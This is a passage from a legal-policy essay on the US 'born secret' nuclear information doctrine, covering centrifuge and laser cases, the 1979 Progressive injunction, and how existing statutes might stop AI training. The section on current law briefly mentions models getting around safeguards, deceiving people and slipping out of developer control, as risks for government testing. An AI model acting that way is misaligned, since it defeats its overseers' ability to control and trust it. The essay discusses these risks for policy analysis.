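### Gas centrifuges in the 1960s

The government's most successful attempt to keep private firms out of a line of research involved the gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. The United States enriched its uranium by another method, gaseous diffusion, in three enormous government plants. Centrifuge plants could be much smaller and needed only 10 to 15 percent as much power, according to Abajian and Fishman's *Supplying enriched uranium* (1973). Those advantages attracted businesses and also made a plant easier to hide.

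In *Control of and Cooperation in Gas Centrifuge Research and Development Technology* (1960), the AEC told the State Department that 20 to 30 foreign countries might soon have the means to build a production plant. A report by Union Carbide, an AEC contractor, found that a small clandestine plant would not be very hard to build (National Security Archive, 2012). Much of the new work was German, so an American secrecy rule alone could not contain it, and Secretary of State Christian Herter sought an understanding with allied governments. News of the talks leaked, and in October 1960 *The New York Times* ran a front-page story. The National Security Archive concludes that this and similar coverage made the centrifuge's potential better known around the world.

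The AEC at first gave some American companies access permits, and four began private centrifuge research under them but gave it up at the AEC's request. Quist dates the requests to the mid to late 1960s and mentions no court order or compensation. The companies had little reason to fight the requests. Even if they had won the right to continue, they would have needed an AEC license to build a plant, and the AEC was also the main supplier of enriched uranium to the non-communist world.

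Centrifuge work did not stop. The AEC paid Union Carbide and the Garrett Corporation to continue it, and by 1973 some of its early machines had been running for more than eight years. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to pool their research, and three years later they had three pilot plants under construction.

In June 1971 the AEC announced that it would open enrichment technology to industry. It selected seven companies, including General Electric, Exxon Nuclear and Westinghouse, gave them its classified information on both methods and let them do independent research. One of the seven, Electro-Nucleonics, also held an AEC contract for centrifuge components. Abajian and Fishman were executives of that company, so they had a stake in the policy. They complained that no private firm had yet offered to build an enrichment plant, partly because the AEC still classified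 the detailed cost figures that investors would want.

Private firms therefore lost several years, which the AEC gained by keeping the work in its own program. When the AEC wanted private money for new plants, its secrecy made that money harder to get.

### KMS Fusion

Keith Brueckner, a physicist who had consulted for the government's weapons laboratories, thought lasers could produce fusion energy commercially. He joined Keeve "Kip" Siegel, a physics professor turned entrepreneur whose initials gave the company its name. In October 1969 Brueckner told the government what he was doing, and officials ordered the two men to suspend work immediately, according to Scienceline (2015). The order infuriated Siegel. Officials thought the idea was too close to the then-secret hydrogen bomb, and that Brueckner was trying to profit from what he had learned as a government contractor.

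The legal basis for the order was not entirely clear. Fusion fuel is not special nuclear material, so the material and energy branches of the definition did not fit well. The weapons branch was probably the government's best ground, but it depended on how much the company's ideas had in common with a bomb. Section 227 also applied to Brueckner himself, as a former contractor, and he could not easily show that his ideas owed nothing to his classified work. The government's laboratory at Livermore in California had been working on laser fusion since 1962, according to *Laser Fusion*, a memoir by the program's scientific leader.

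The suspension did not last. Notes of an interview with Brueckner, published by the American Institute of Physics, mention the company's attempts to take out patents and the AEC's approval for it to continue. GAO's *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc.* (1978) describes two later government contracts with the company, one in 1976 to build and run a new laser and conduct experiments, and another in 1977. GAO found that the company had met the terms of both and made several unique contributions to manufacturing fuel targets.

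Siegel and Brueckner thus got permission and eventually public money, though under official supervision. Alex Wellerstein told Inverse that the company later fell apart, having achieved much less than Brueckner promised. He also said that Brueckner's patent filings led the government to declassify some of Livermore's earliest work. Other parts of Livermore's work stayed secret until December 1993, when the Energy Department decided to release them, according to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994).

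The details warrant some caution. The files were secret for decades, and Scienceline reports that Wellerstein had to reconstruct the history partly through Freedom of Information requests. Bryan Siebert, a former head of classification at the Energy Department, has said that one widely read account of the case is "inaccurate in many ways", but he recalled that the department considered some of the company's technology classified.

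### A student's bomb design

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed an atomic bomb on paper for a physics project supervised by Freeman Dyson. He worked from public documents to show that a terrorist group could do the same. If the design was sound, it plainly fell within the weapons branch of the definition, and Phillips, who had no clearance, was in principle not entitled to possess it.

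The government did not prosecute him, and it is hard to see how a prosecution could have succeeded. Producing the design was not an offense. Showing it to his professor was a disclosure, but a student handing in an assignment has no obvious reason to believe it will be used against the United States. Section 227 did not apply to him. He received a good grade and publicity, and in 1978 he published a book about the episode.

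Phillips had finished the work before officials could have known about it, so the government had no research program to halt and could hope only to control who saw the paper. Phillips said a Pakistani official had tried to obtain it, which is the sort of risk the born-secret rule exists to prevent. But Phillips's own restraint did at least as much as any threat of punishment to keep the design from spreading.

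### SILEX laser enrichment

The Australian company Silex Systems began developing a laser process for enriching uranium in 1992. In 1996 USEC, an enrichment company that had grown out of the US government's program, bought the rights to evaluate and develop the process. The US and Australian governments signed an agreement in May 2000 to help bring the process to market in the United States. A year later, the US energy secretary classified parts of the process as Restricted Data.

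This was the first decision under the 1998 rule. The department issued the notice on June 19, 2001, and it appeared in the Federal Register on June 26, the date Quist gives for the decision. The notice covers "certain elements" of the process, which it describes as privately generated, but does not order anyone to stop. An official called the procedure "non-adversarial", and the owners did not contest it.

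SILEX was not the only private work to be classified, and Secrecy News had to correct its claim that it was. Weston-Dawkes recalled at least one other case, involving a similar laser process, and Siebert pointed to KMS Fusion. SILEX is still the best documented case because the 1998 rule required a public notice.

According to Silex Systems' *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology*, both governments classified the technology in June 2001, which placed the project under each country's nuclear security rules. Development continued under these controls. The NRC later licensed General Electric-Hitachi to build a plant in North Carolina using the process, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which was among the groups that opposed it as a proliferation risk. In 2016 the Energy Department agreed to sell more than 200,000 tonnes of leftover uranium compound to the venture developing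 SILEX, for use in a possible plant in Kentucky.

The owners gave up the freedom to publish and to choose their staff and partners without official approval. In return they kept the technology and a way into the American market. Secrecy may have suited them, since a company has reasons to hide a valuable process from competitors. Their consent is therefore poor evidence of what would happen if the government classified the work of a firm that wanted to publish.

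### Supervision more than a halt

Three of these cases involved companies, and secrecy alone did not permanently end the company's line of work in any of them. The centrifuge firms stopped for several years, KMS Fusion stopped for a shorter time, and SILEX did not stop. The usual result was a supervised business with cleared staff, sometimes with a government contract.

The doctrine probably mattered most in bargaining, because it gave officials a reason to approach a company and the company a reason to be careful. In 1950 the AEC asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, and the magazine destroyed 3,000 printed copies, though no court had ordered it to. But the companies had other reasons to cooperate. They needed licenses, access to government research or government business, and several of the people involved had worked for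 the government. None of the cases clearly shows what would happen if a company that did not need the government refused to comply.

Officials would have much less leverage over a frontier AI developer, because it does not depend on the government for its basic materials and its staff mostly have no clearances to lose. A secrecy rule might still get the developer to negotiate, which has some value.

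### Overbreadth and independent discovery

Critics have attacked the definition from the start. Two early commentators, quoted by Quist, compared the information rules to those of a tribe guarding an image of its war god for fear that somebody would copy it. A more practical complaint is that a rule covering "all data" gives officials too much discretion. Because almost everything on the subject starts out secret, they can withhold a particular fact without explaining why it is dangerous. Donald Woodbridge, a former classification officer, said the words "born classified" gave his profession "unanswerable authority". Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) calls the policy "constitutionally questionable".

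The government argues that the harm does not depend on where the information came from. Drawings published by a start-up would help a country build a secret enrichment plant as much as drawings stolen from a federal laboratory. A law that protected only government information would still allow the start-up to publish, and this gap became more important as private firms began working on centrifuges and lasers. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* describes how companies hoping to profit from both technologies ran into some of the government's most closely guarded secrets.

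This argument is right about the harm, but it faces the atomic scientists' old objection that other people can find the same facts. Wellerstein recounts that nine young physicists wrote a manuscript as a statement about the futility of scientific secrecy. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) gives the hydrogen bomb as an example. American officials debated in secret in 1949 whether to develop it, and Soviet scientists recognized the possibility on their own. The book argues that secrecy mainly kept the American public out of the decision. DeVolpi and his colleagues actively supported the magazine in the *Progressive* dispute, but they accept that secrecy can slow the spread of dangerous weapons.

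The centrifuge restrictions may have caused some useful delay, although pilot plants were going up in Europe within a few years, and nobody can say how much sooner other countries would have had the technology without the restrictions. The government could have obtained much of this delay without an automatic rule, by requiring private researchers to report certain results and giving officials power to restrict those results quickly. That is close to what the AEC asked of enrichment researchers in 1972, and the 1998 rule also relies on a specific decision by a named official.

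An automatic rule applies before officials hear of a discovery, but this helps only if the discoverer knows enough about the law to keep the discovery secret. The rule also leaves many people who have found nothing dangerous unsure whether they may discuss their own work. Nuclear physicists could at least tell from a short list of subjects when their work was close to being restricted. A definition covering "all data" on a field as wide as machine learning would give researchers much less warning.

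## The 1979 Progressive case

*The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000, refused to come to terms with the government, unlike all the companies whose work the government classified. The government won a court order blocking publication of the magazine's article on the hydrogen bomb, kept the order in force for six months, and dropped the case before a higher court could rule.

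### The article and the restraining order

In 1978 the magazine's editors asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had taken only a few undergraduate science courses, to investigate secrecy in the nuclear weapons program. DeVolpi and colleagues, who reviewed a draft, say he spent six months reading public material, touring weapons plants with the Energy Department's permission and questioning people in the field. He would work out a possible answer and ask someone knowledgeable whether it was right. He wanted to show that the country's most famous secret was easy to find, and that secrecy therefore kept voters ignorant without stopping foreign governments.

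A graduate student who was reviewing a draft of the article passed it to George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT. Rathjens urged the editors not to print it and, when they refused, gave it to the Energy Department. The editors then sent the department their own copy and asked it to check the technical accuracy. DeVolpi and colleagues date the editors' submission to early March, but *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren 1979, 467 F. Supp. 990) gives February 27, 1979.

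On March 1 the department's general counsel phoned the editors to say that the article contained Restricted Data. An assistant secretary met them the next day, said the government objected only to certain passages, about a fifth of the text, and offered to help rewrite them. On March 7 the magazine's lawyer answered that the magazine would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued on March 8, and on March 9 Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, issued a temporary restraining order to block publication until a fuller hearing.

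The next day, Energy Secretary James Schlesinger phoned editors at four large newspapers, partly to keep them from printing the article themselves. When one asked whether he was worried about the precedent or the article, he said both, and that "either would be sufficient."

### Prior restraint and the Pentagon Papers

A prior restraint is a government order or rule that forbids speech before it happens. It keeps a work from readers based on a prediction of harm, whereas prosecuting an author after publication lets the public read the work and a jury consider what harm it did. American courts therefore presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. The Supreme Court allowed a narrow exception in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), saying that in wartime the government could stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships.

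The leading case arose in 1971, when the Nixon administration tried to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. In *New York Times Co. v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers. A joint opinion a few paragraphs long held that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justification. The justices gave their fuller reasons separately.

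The best-known test comes from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion, which Justice Byron White joined. Stewart thought officials were right to want some of the documents kept secret, but he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". The word "surely" rules out speculation. "Direct" and "immediate" make it hard to rely on harm that depends on a long series of later choices by other people.

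Justice William Brennan wanted an even stricter rule. To get even a brief restraining order, the government would have to prove that publication would inevitably cause something like the loss of a troopship at sea. He was willing to assume that a restraint might also be justified in peacetime if the information would set off a nuclear holocaust. Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas would have allowed no restraint at all.

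White, however, stressed that Congress had passed no law authorizing an injunction against the newspapers, and he limited his conclusion to cases where no such law existed. He also warned that the newspapers might still face prosecution after they published. Only two justices had joined the famous standard, and White, one of the two, had suggested that a suitable statute might change the result.

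### How Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers

On March 26, after reading many sworn statements, Warren issued a preliminary injunction to stop publication until a full trial. Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"* puts the blocked article at 3,350 words.

Warren saw several differences from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case. The Pentagon Papers described events three to twenty years old, whereas Morland's article explained how a current weapon worked. Warren also thought the government had shown little danger in 1971 beyond embarrassment, while in 1979 the secretaries of state and defense both swore that the article would help spread hydrogen bombs. The most vital difference, he said, was that the Atomic Energy Act prohibited the disclosure and let the government ask for an injunction.

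His account understates the 1971 danger. Justice White wrote that he was confident the documents would do "substantial damage to public interests", yet he voted to let the newspapers print them. The Supreme Court had thus accepted a risk of real harm to protect a free press.

The argument from the statute is better because it answers White directly. But Stewart had said only that the courts would have to decide whether such a law was constitutional if Congress passed one. The magazine's lawyers argued that the Act could survive only if it required the same proof of harm as Stewart's test. Warren did not have to choose between the Act's standard and Stewart's test, since he found that the government had met both. He also said he would have granted the injunction even without a statute, which makes it hard to see why the statute was the most vital difference.

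There was also a dispute about whether the Act covered publishing. Goodale (1979), in *‘Born Classified’*, a column published three days before the ruling, pointed out that the Act forbids people to "communicate, transmit, or disclose" Restricted Data but does not mention publishing. A judge in the Pentagon Papers litigation had decided that "communicate" in the similarly worded Espionage Act did not cover newspapers. Goodale was an executive of the New York Times Company, so he had an interest in the answer. Warren held that the three verbs included magazine publication. That is probably the more natural reading of "disclose", but a Congress that wanted to restrain publication would do better to include the word "publish".

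### What the editors had "reason to believe"

Under section 224, the government had to show that the editors had "reason to believe" somebody would use the data against the United States or to a foreign nation's advantage. Erwin Knoll, the editor, and Samuel Day, the managing editor, swore they had no such reason. Knoll said he was "totally convinced" the article would benefit the country.

Warren found against the editors anyway, so he must have been asking what the facts gave them reason to believe, not what they sincerely thought. The government had argued that its officials gave the editors that reason by warning them about the article. Warren listed the warnings in his findings but did not say how much weight he gave them.

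If a government warning is enough to establish the required state of mind, an official can establish it with a phone call. An author who asks the government to check an article would then be in a worse legal position than one who publishes without asking. That would be a bad incentive in any system that relies on people to report dangerous discoveries.

Warren also restated the test more loosely than Congress had written it. The Act refers to how the data will be used, while Warren asked whether publication "would injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation". Almost any good technical article gives some advantage to a foreign reader. The defense tried to narrow the phrase by citing an earlier espionage ruling, in which Judge Learned Hand reasoned that condensing and rearranging public information gives a foreign country no forbidden advantage. The central factual dispute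 was whether Morland had merely rearranged public facts.

### Can public facts add up to a secret?

The government admitted that some of the article's contents were public, but its main claim was that the article also contained a core of unpublished information. It also claimed, more boldly, that an author could create a secret by combining facts that were harmless on their own.

There is a good argument for the bolder claim. The public literature on a hard technical problem contains many guesses, most of them wrong or useless. Someone who selects the right ones and shows how they fit together can save a weapons program years of work. Warren gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who overlooked a basic point about chain reactions, an error that other physicists took about a year to notice. A capable person can evidently also get something new from published material, as in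 Warren's example of G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

Goodale replied that all invention combines known facts. He added that the government's theory would have let a court stop the Princeton student John Phillips from publishing his bomb paper.

The scientists disagreed about how much Morland had added. Hans Bethe, the Nobel laureate whose own article the AEC had censored in 1950, said in a sworn statement for the government that the public literature did not reveal the concepts Morland described. He said that getting from public facts to the article would take "extensive analysis and creativity", and that publication would substantially hasten other countries' work. Jack Rosengren, a weapons physicist and government consultant, said the article went far beyond anything in print.

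Theodore Postol, a physicist who had never worked on weapons, said in a sworn statement for the defense that a competent physicist could reach the same ideas from published sources within hours. Seven other physicists supported him in nearly identical statements. Ray Kidder, a senior weapons physicist at the government's Livermore laboratory, called Rosengren's statement misleading and partly wrong. His evidence carries particular weight because he knew the real designs and was contradicting his employer's side. Kosta Tsipis, an academic physicist, thought the article did not contain nearly enough information to build a weapon but could help another country build one sooner.

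The American Civil Liberties Union asked Warren to appoint independent experts, but he declined because he thought they would only add more opinions. He also wrote that the one inescapable conclusion from the statements was that wise and patriotic people could hold opposite views. Under a test that requires damage to be certain, honest disagreement among qualified experts ought to favor the publisher.

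The government's theory of combination correctly describes how knowledge grows, but it makes a poor legal rule because no author can tell in advance which combination of public facts will be treated as secret. The theory was also weak on the facts, since a foreign weapons program would employ people with far more training than Morland. Such a program could not easily get official confirmation that he was right. In a sealed memorandum that later became public, the government conceded that by suing it had confirmed the article was "essentially correct".

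### The two possible mistakes

Warren then compared the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He reasoned that voters can repeal a bad law and a higher court can reverse a bad ruling, but nobody can correct a mistake that costs human lives. He called this the "disparity of risk" and ruled for the government.

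The comparison omits probability. A fuller version would stop the article only if

p × H > L

where p is the chance that publication leads to a nuclear war that would not otherwise happen, H is the harm from that war, and L is the loss from censorship. If H is the death of everyone, almost any p above zero is enough and L hardly matters. The government could then suppress any article for which it could describe some path to catastrophe, however unlikely.

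Warren's own account of the facts suggests that p was small. He thought the article was "probably not" a do-it-yourself guide, because a builder would need a large industrial base and a team of gifted scientists. He thought it "could possibly" help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster. That country would still have to decide to build the bomb, succeed, and then use it.

Warren sounds more certain in his formal findings, where he writes that publication "will result" in direct, immediate and irreparable damage, but the damage he describes is faster progress by other countries. He was fairly sure of this smaller harm and used the much larger harm of annihilation to outweigh the First Amendment. Stewart's test would require the government to prove that a single harm was both grave and nearly certain.

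The editors believed that secrecy made nuclear war more likely by keeping the public out of decisions about weapons. If they were right, wrongly stopping the article could also lead to deaths. Warren replied that nobody needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. This was a reasonable point about this article, and DeVolpi and colleagues had themselves told the magazine that Morland could make his case with much less detail. But Warren's point would not help a judge decide whether to stop an article whose political argument depended on its technical content.

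Warren restrained only the technical passages, and he relied on a finding that some of the concepts were missing from public sources, so the government could not have used his reasoning to stop an ordinary essay against nuclear weapons. The Act covers only a few subjects, but Warren gave up that limit when he said that he would have ruled the same way without the Act. The Federation of American Scientists, in a brief that he praised, foresaw similar conflicts over recombinant DNA and other technologies. Most importantly, Warren set no threshold for how probable a catastrophe must be before the government can stop someone from writing about it.

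A defender of Warren could answer that Stewart's test, read strictly, would protect almost every disclosure about weapons, because the harm always depends on what readers do later. A government that waited for certainty would usually act too late. This serious objection supports a rule that accepts less than certainty, but the rule would still need to require evidence of a substantial risk and of how much time a restraint would gain.

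Warren seems to have disliked using the power. Before the injunction took effect, he offered the parties mediation by a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge, which would report in ten days. He gave both sides until two o'clock that afternoon to accept. They did not agree, and he entered the injunction the same day.

### The appeal and the government's withdrawal

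The press had been cautious at first. On March 11 *The New York Times* called a week or two of restraint tolerable, but two weeks later it condemned the government's case.

In June the defendants asked Warren to lift the injunction because the secret was already public. They had found that two weapons reports, declassified by mistake, had been on the open shelves of a library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory for several years. They also cited newspaper and magazine articles, some published since March.

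In his second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) refused on June 15 to lift the injunction. He held that an accidental declassification did not put the reports in the public domain, and he dismissed the press articles as speculation. He could not tell whether foreign scientists had copied the reports, and he concluded that there was "no showing that the injunction became ineffectual". This effectively required the magazine to prove that the restraint had become useless, although the government is supposed to carry the burden of proof in prior restraint cases. He also said that information on possibly two of the article's three key concepts was already available when he issued the injunction. The case for suppression therefore rested mainly on the third.

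The appeal moved slowly. The appeals court had set a hearing for September 10, and on June 21 one of its judges refused part of a request for an earlier date (U.S. Supreme Court, 1979). In *Morland v. Sprecher* (1979), decided on July 2, the Supreme Court declined to order an earlier hearing. It said the defendants had given up any right to one by choosing not to base their request for speed on the claim that the restraint was unconstitutional. Three appeals judges heard the case in mid-September. By then the government was also arguing that the First Amendment does not protect technical information, a much broader claim than Warren had needed for his ruling.

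Meanwhile, other people were working out the same material. DeVolpi and three colleagues wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain that the government's public statements had confirmed Morland's account. The Energy Department classified their letter, but seven newspapers published it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*.

Charles Hansen, a 32-year-old computer programmer in California, had been running a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public sources. He sent the entries to the Energy Department and promised that the first one it classified would win. He then wrote a letter to Senator Charles Percy setting out his own conclusions, without having seen Morland's description. The department classified that letter too and obtained a restraining order against the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley. This second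 suit, an offshoot of the first, slightly qualifies Quist's statement that the *Progressive* case was the only one of its kind.

On September 16 a different newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed Hansen's letter. The government withdrew its case against *The Progressive* the next day, saying the letter had revealed the secret. The magazine ran Morland's article as its cover story in November 1979. The Justice Department opened a criminal inquiry into possible leaks but announced in September 1980 that it would not prosecute anyone.

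### What the case settles

The case produced one preliminary ruling, by trial judge Warren. He decided that publication would "likely" violate the Act and that the government had shown enough to stop the article until trial, but there was no trial. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's October 1 entry in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) reads "DISMISSED" and gives no reasons. The First Amendment Encyclopedia says that the appeals court vacated the injunction, but the court's entry does not mention this. A district judge's ruling does not bind other judges, so a future court could follow Warren's or ignore it.

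No court held that the born-secret doctrine is constitutional. Warren concluded that the relevant sections were not vague or overbroad as applied to these defendants, and he applied them to a private citizen's article. He thereby assumed that the government could control information it had never owned. He did not examine that assumption separately, as he would have had to if Morland had indisputably worked everything out alone. In sealed statements, two government experts claimed that Morland must have had help from somebody with access to secrets. Morland had not seen these statements when he tried to answer the charge. DeVolpi and colleagues, who were partisans in the case, think this accusation strongly affected the judge.

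The withdrawal let the magazine print its article and spared the government a possible appellate ruling against the born-secret doctrine. Anthony Lewis, a *New York Times* columnist, thought the six months of restraint would become a precedent for later administrations. The government can cite the case to show that a judge once approved such a restraint, but it is not strong authority for a new statute, including one aimed at AI research.

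### Why the restraint failed

The government could go to court before publication only because Rathjens and then the editors had sent it the article. White had remarked in 1971 that publication usually happens before officials know there is anything to stop. *The Progressive* also had an office, a lawyer and a printing deadline, which made it easy to restrain. Someone who mailed copies of the article to several newspapers without warning would have been much harder to stop.

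The injunction bound the magazine, its editors, Morland and people acting with them, but not Hansen or the *Press Connection*. The government would have needed a new order for each new author or newspaper, and the publicity from the first order gave more people a reason to try to publish. The *Chicago Tribune*, which did not usually side with left-wing magazines, told the government that it planned to print parts of Hansen's letter and dared officials to stop it.

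Keeping the case secret was also difficult. The government removed page references from one of Postol's statements before releasing it, but left the same references attached to another. Anyone who compared the two could see which pages officials thought were sensitive. Secret evidence made the trial less fair to the defendants, and it did not reliably protect the secret.

The injunction delayed Morland's article by just over six months. Warren thought that even a delay could be valuable, and sometimes it is, but nobody has shown that this one slowed a foreign weapons program. The order against *The Progressive* became pointless once a newspaper printed much the same information, which a programmer in California had worked out. An order closing a reactor doesn't have this weakness, because the reactor stays closed whatever other engineers know.

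## What current United States law can already stop

No federal statute plainly lets the government order a private company to stop training an AI model inside the United States. Several older laws come close in some respects, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used one of them, export law, to take two frontier models off the market within hours. Anyone drafting a new statute needs to know how far these laws go, partly because opponents will argue that the government already has enough power.

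### Nuclear secrets in a model's answers and weights

Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the Atomic Energy Act may already apply to some AI systems. A model that works out part of a bomb design from public sources could produce Restricted Data, just as a student or a journalist could. If it gives the design to a user, they argue, it may well violate the Act by communicating Restricted Data. The energy secretary or the NRC could subpoena the developer to examine a suspect model, and the attorney general could seek an injunction, as in the *Progressive* case.

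Zhang and Henderson treat published weights differently from a model that a company runs on its own computers. The company can filter its model's answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. Filtering is extremely difficult once anyone can download the weights. If users could retrieve nuclear secrets from them, the weights might be born secret from the moment training put the information there. Zhang and Henderson suggest that this may apply only to the weights that hold the nuclear information. But those would be hard to separate from the rest, so an injunction would probably block the whole model, which is the closest the Act comes to a halt order for AI.

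One weak point in the argument is deciding who communicated the secret. The Act applies to persons, and a model is not a person in law, so prosecutors would have to treat the developer as the source of an answer that none of its employees wrote or saw. A user who extracted the answer with a long series of clever questions might seem more responsible than the developer. The government's case is easier when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the company itself decides to release the file.

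The government's case would also be weak on what the developer knew, because it would again have to meet section 224's "reason to believe" test. Zhang and Henderson point to developers' own warnings, such as a 2024 statement by the AI company Anthropic that it was "substantially closer" to seeing real nuclear, biological and cyber risks from its models. They also note that Warren seemed to infer the *Progressive* editors' state of mind from the danger of the article. But a general warning about future models is weak evidence that a particular answer is Restricted Data. Employees without clearances cannot check the answer against the real secrets, and models often invent plausible technical detail.

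Zhang and Henderson see a "high chance" of liability even when a model has only combined public sources. That seems too confident, given how little the *Progressive* case resolved. The government would have a much stronger case if its own experts had tested the model and told the developer what they found.

Even a successful case would reach only nuclear content. The Act does not cover a model's ability to break into a power grid or design a virus. A developer could remove nuclear information from the training data, or filter the model's answers, and continue its work. The training run would be lawful even if it produced nuclear secrets. Zhang and Henderson wonder whether restricting information is the right approach once ordinary people have models that can reconstruct it.

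They also warn that the Act might override state laws on nuclear risks from AI, because it has no clause preserving them. The drafter of an AI statute should say which state laws remain in force.

### The ATOMIC Act

A bill in Congress, the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), or ATOMIC Act, would create a program for this kind of testing under the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Representatives Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, introduced it on July 27. Deseret News (2026) reports that Maloy wants the tests to come before public deployment.

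According to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, the bill would cover companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI development over the previous five years, and would require them to give the government secure access and technical information. Scientists at the national laboratories would check whether a model could generate sensitive nuclear information, get around its safeguards, deceive people or behave unpredictably in high-stakes settings. The department would report to Congress within a year and then annually during the seven-year program.

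KDXU's account of the bill describes testing and reporting but no power to block a release. The tests could still matter in court, because a developer that had seen a bad result could hardly claim it had no reason to worry about publishing the weights. The bill's spending threshold would leave out smaller companies, including any that built on another developer's published model. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before a new Congress meets in January 2027.

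### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, to make industry serve military needs. Section 101 lets the President require companies to put defense orders ahead of other work. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities to promote the national defense. Section 303 lets the government expand production through purchases and financial support. Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) describes a recent use of Section 303 to increase American oil production and refining.

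The Defense Production Act's allocation power offers the best argument for stopping a training run. Advanced chips are scarce and have military uses, so the President could direct a data center's capacity to defense work and leave too little for the developer. Commerce Department rules under the Act also allow directives ordering a company to refrain from an action. In 1942, during World War II, the government used similar powers to end the production of civilian cars. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticizes presidents of both parties for repeatedly expanding what counts as national defense. That expansion would help a president who wanted to call an AI halt a defense measure.

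The counterargument is that the car factories stopped because the military needed their steel and assembly lines. A president who took chips from a developer only to leave them idle would be using a supply law for another purpose. Before using section 101 to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market. A halt based on the product's danger does not fit that test well.

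The Defense Production Act has a better record for gathering information than for stopping work. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported that the Biden administration would use it to make developers disclose safety test results. That requirement didn't stop any work, and President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025. A drafter could reasonably rely on the Act to find out about a training run, but would need a new law for a dependable power to stop one.

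### The emergency economic powers and the tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the main statute behind American economic sanctions. The President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad. He may then regulate or prohibit many dealings in property, including its use and transfer, if a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest" in it.

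A lawyer defending a halt order would begin with those last two words. Frontier developers have foreign investors and customers, so on a broad reading foreigners have an interest in much of what they own. The law lets the President prohibit the "use" of such property, and a training run uses it. The lawyer could cite, as the foreign threat, a hostile government about to steal the weights. Mark and Scher (2025) concede in *Governing AI R&D* that emergency powers might cover dangerous AI in a true emergency.

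But the danger that most worries supporters of a halt, that a developer loses control of its own model, begins inside the United States. A small foreign shareholding would also be a thin reason for closing an American laboratory. And Congress barred the President from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials", an exception known as the Berman Amendment. A company that had challenged a government order restricting Anthropic's models was already arguing in June 2026 that the models and their answers were such materials, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

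*Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, is the best recent evidence of how the U.S. Supreme Court treats a president's new use of an old emergency law. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to impose tariffs on nearly every trading partner. The Court held 6–3 that the statute did not allow this. The government relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in the statute, but Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that they "cannot bear such weight".

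The six justices agreed that a power to regulate does not include a power to tax. Roberts and two others also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for decisions of vast significance, and said it applies to emergency statutes too. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine looks weaker after the case. That does little to help anyone who wants to stretch IEEPA, since the justices who did not use the doctrine also ruled against the President.

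The ruling leaves some room for a halt order. Tariffs raise money, and the Court said that none of the nine verbs in IEEPA includes that power. A halt raises no money, and "prohibit" is one of the nine verbs, so the government would have a better textual argument for this kind of action than it had for tariffs. It would still have to show a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property. Roberts and the two justices who joined that part of his opinion also found it significant that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century. A president who used it to stop American research would probably face a similar objection.

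Lower courts ruled against the tariffs but put those rulings on hold, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court decided, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains. By then the government had collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review. A legally doubtful AI halt might likewise last for months, which could be long enough to deal with a short emergency. But a court could also suspend the order on the first day.

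### Export controls and the order against Anthropic

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Under the department's "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. The rule does not cover sharing it with citizens or lawful permanent residents. The department can impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

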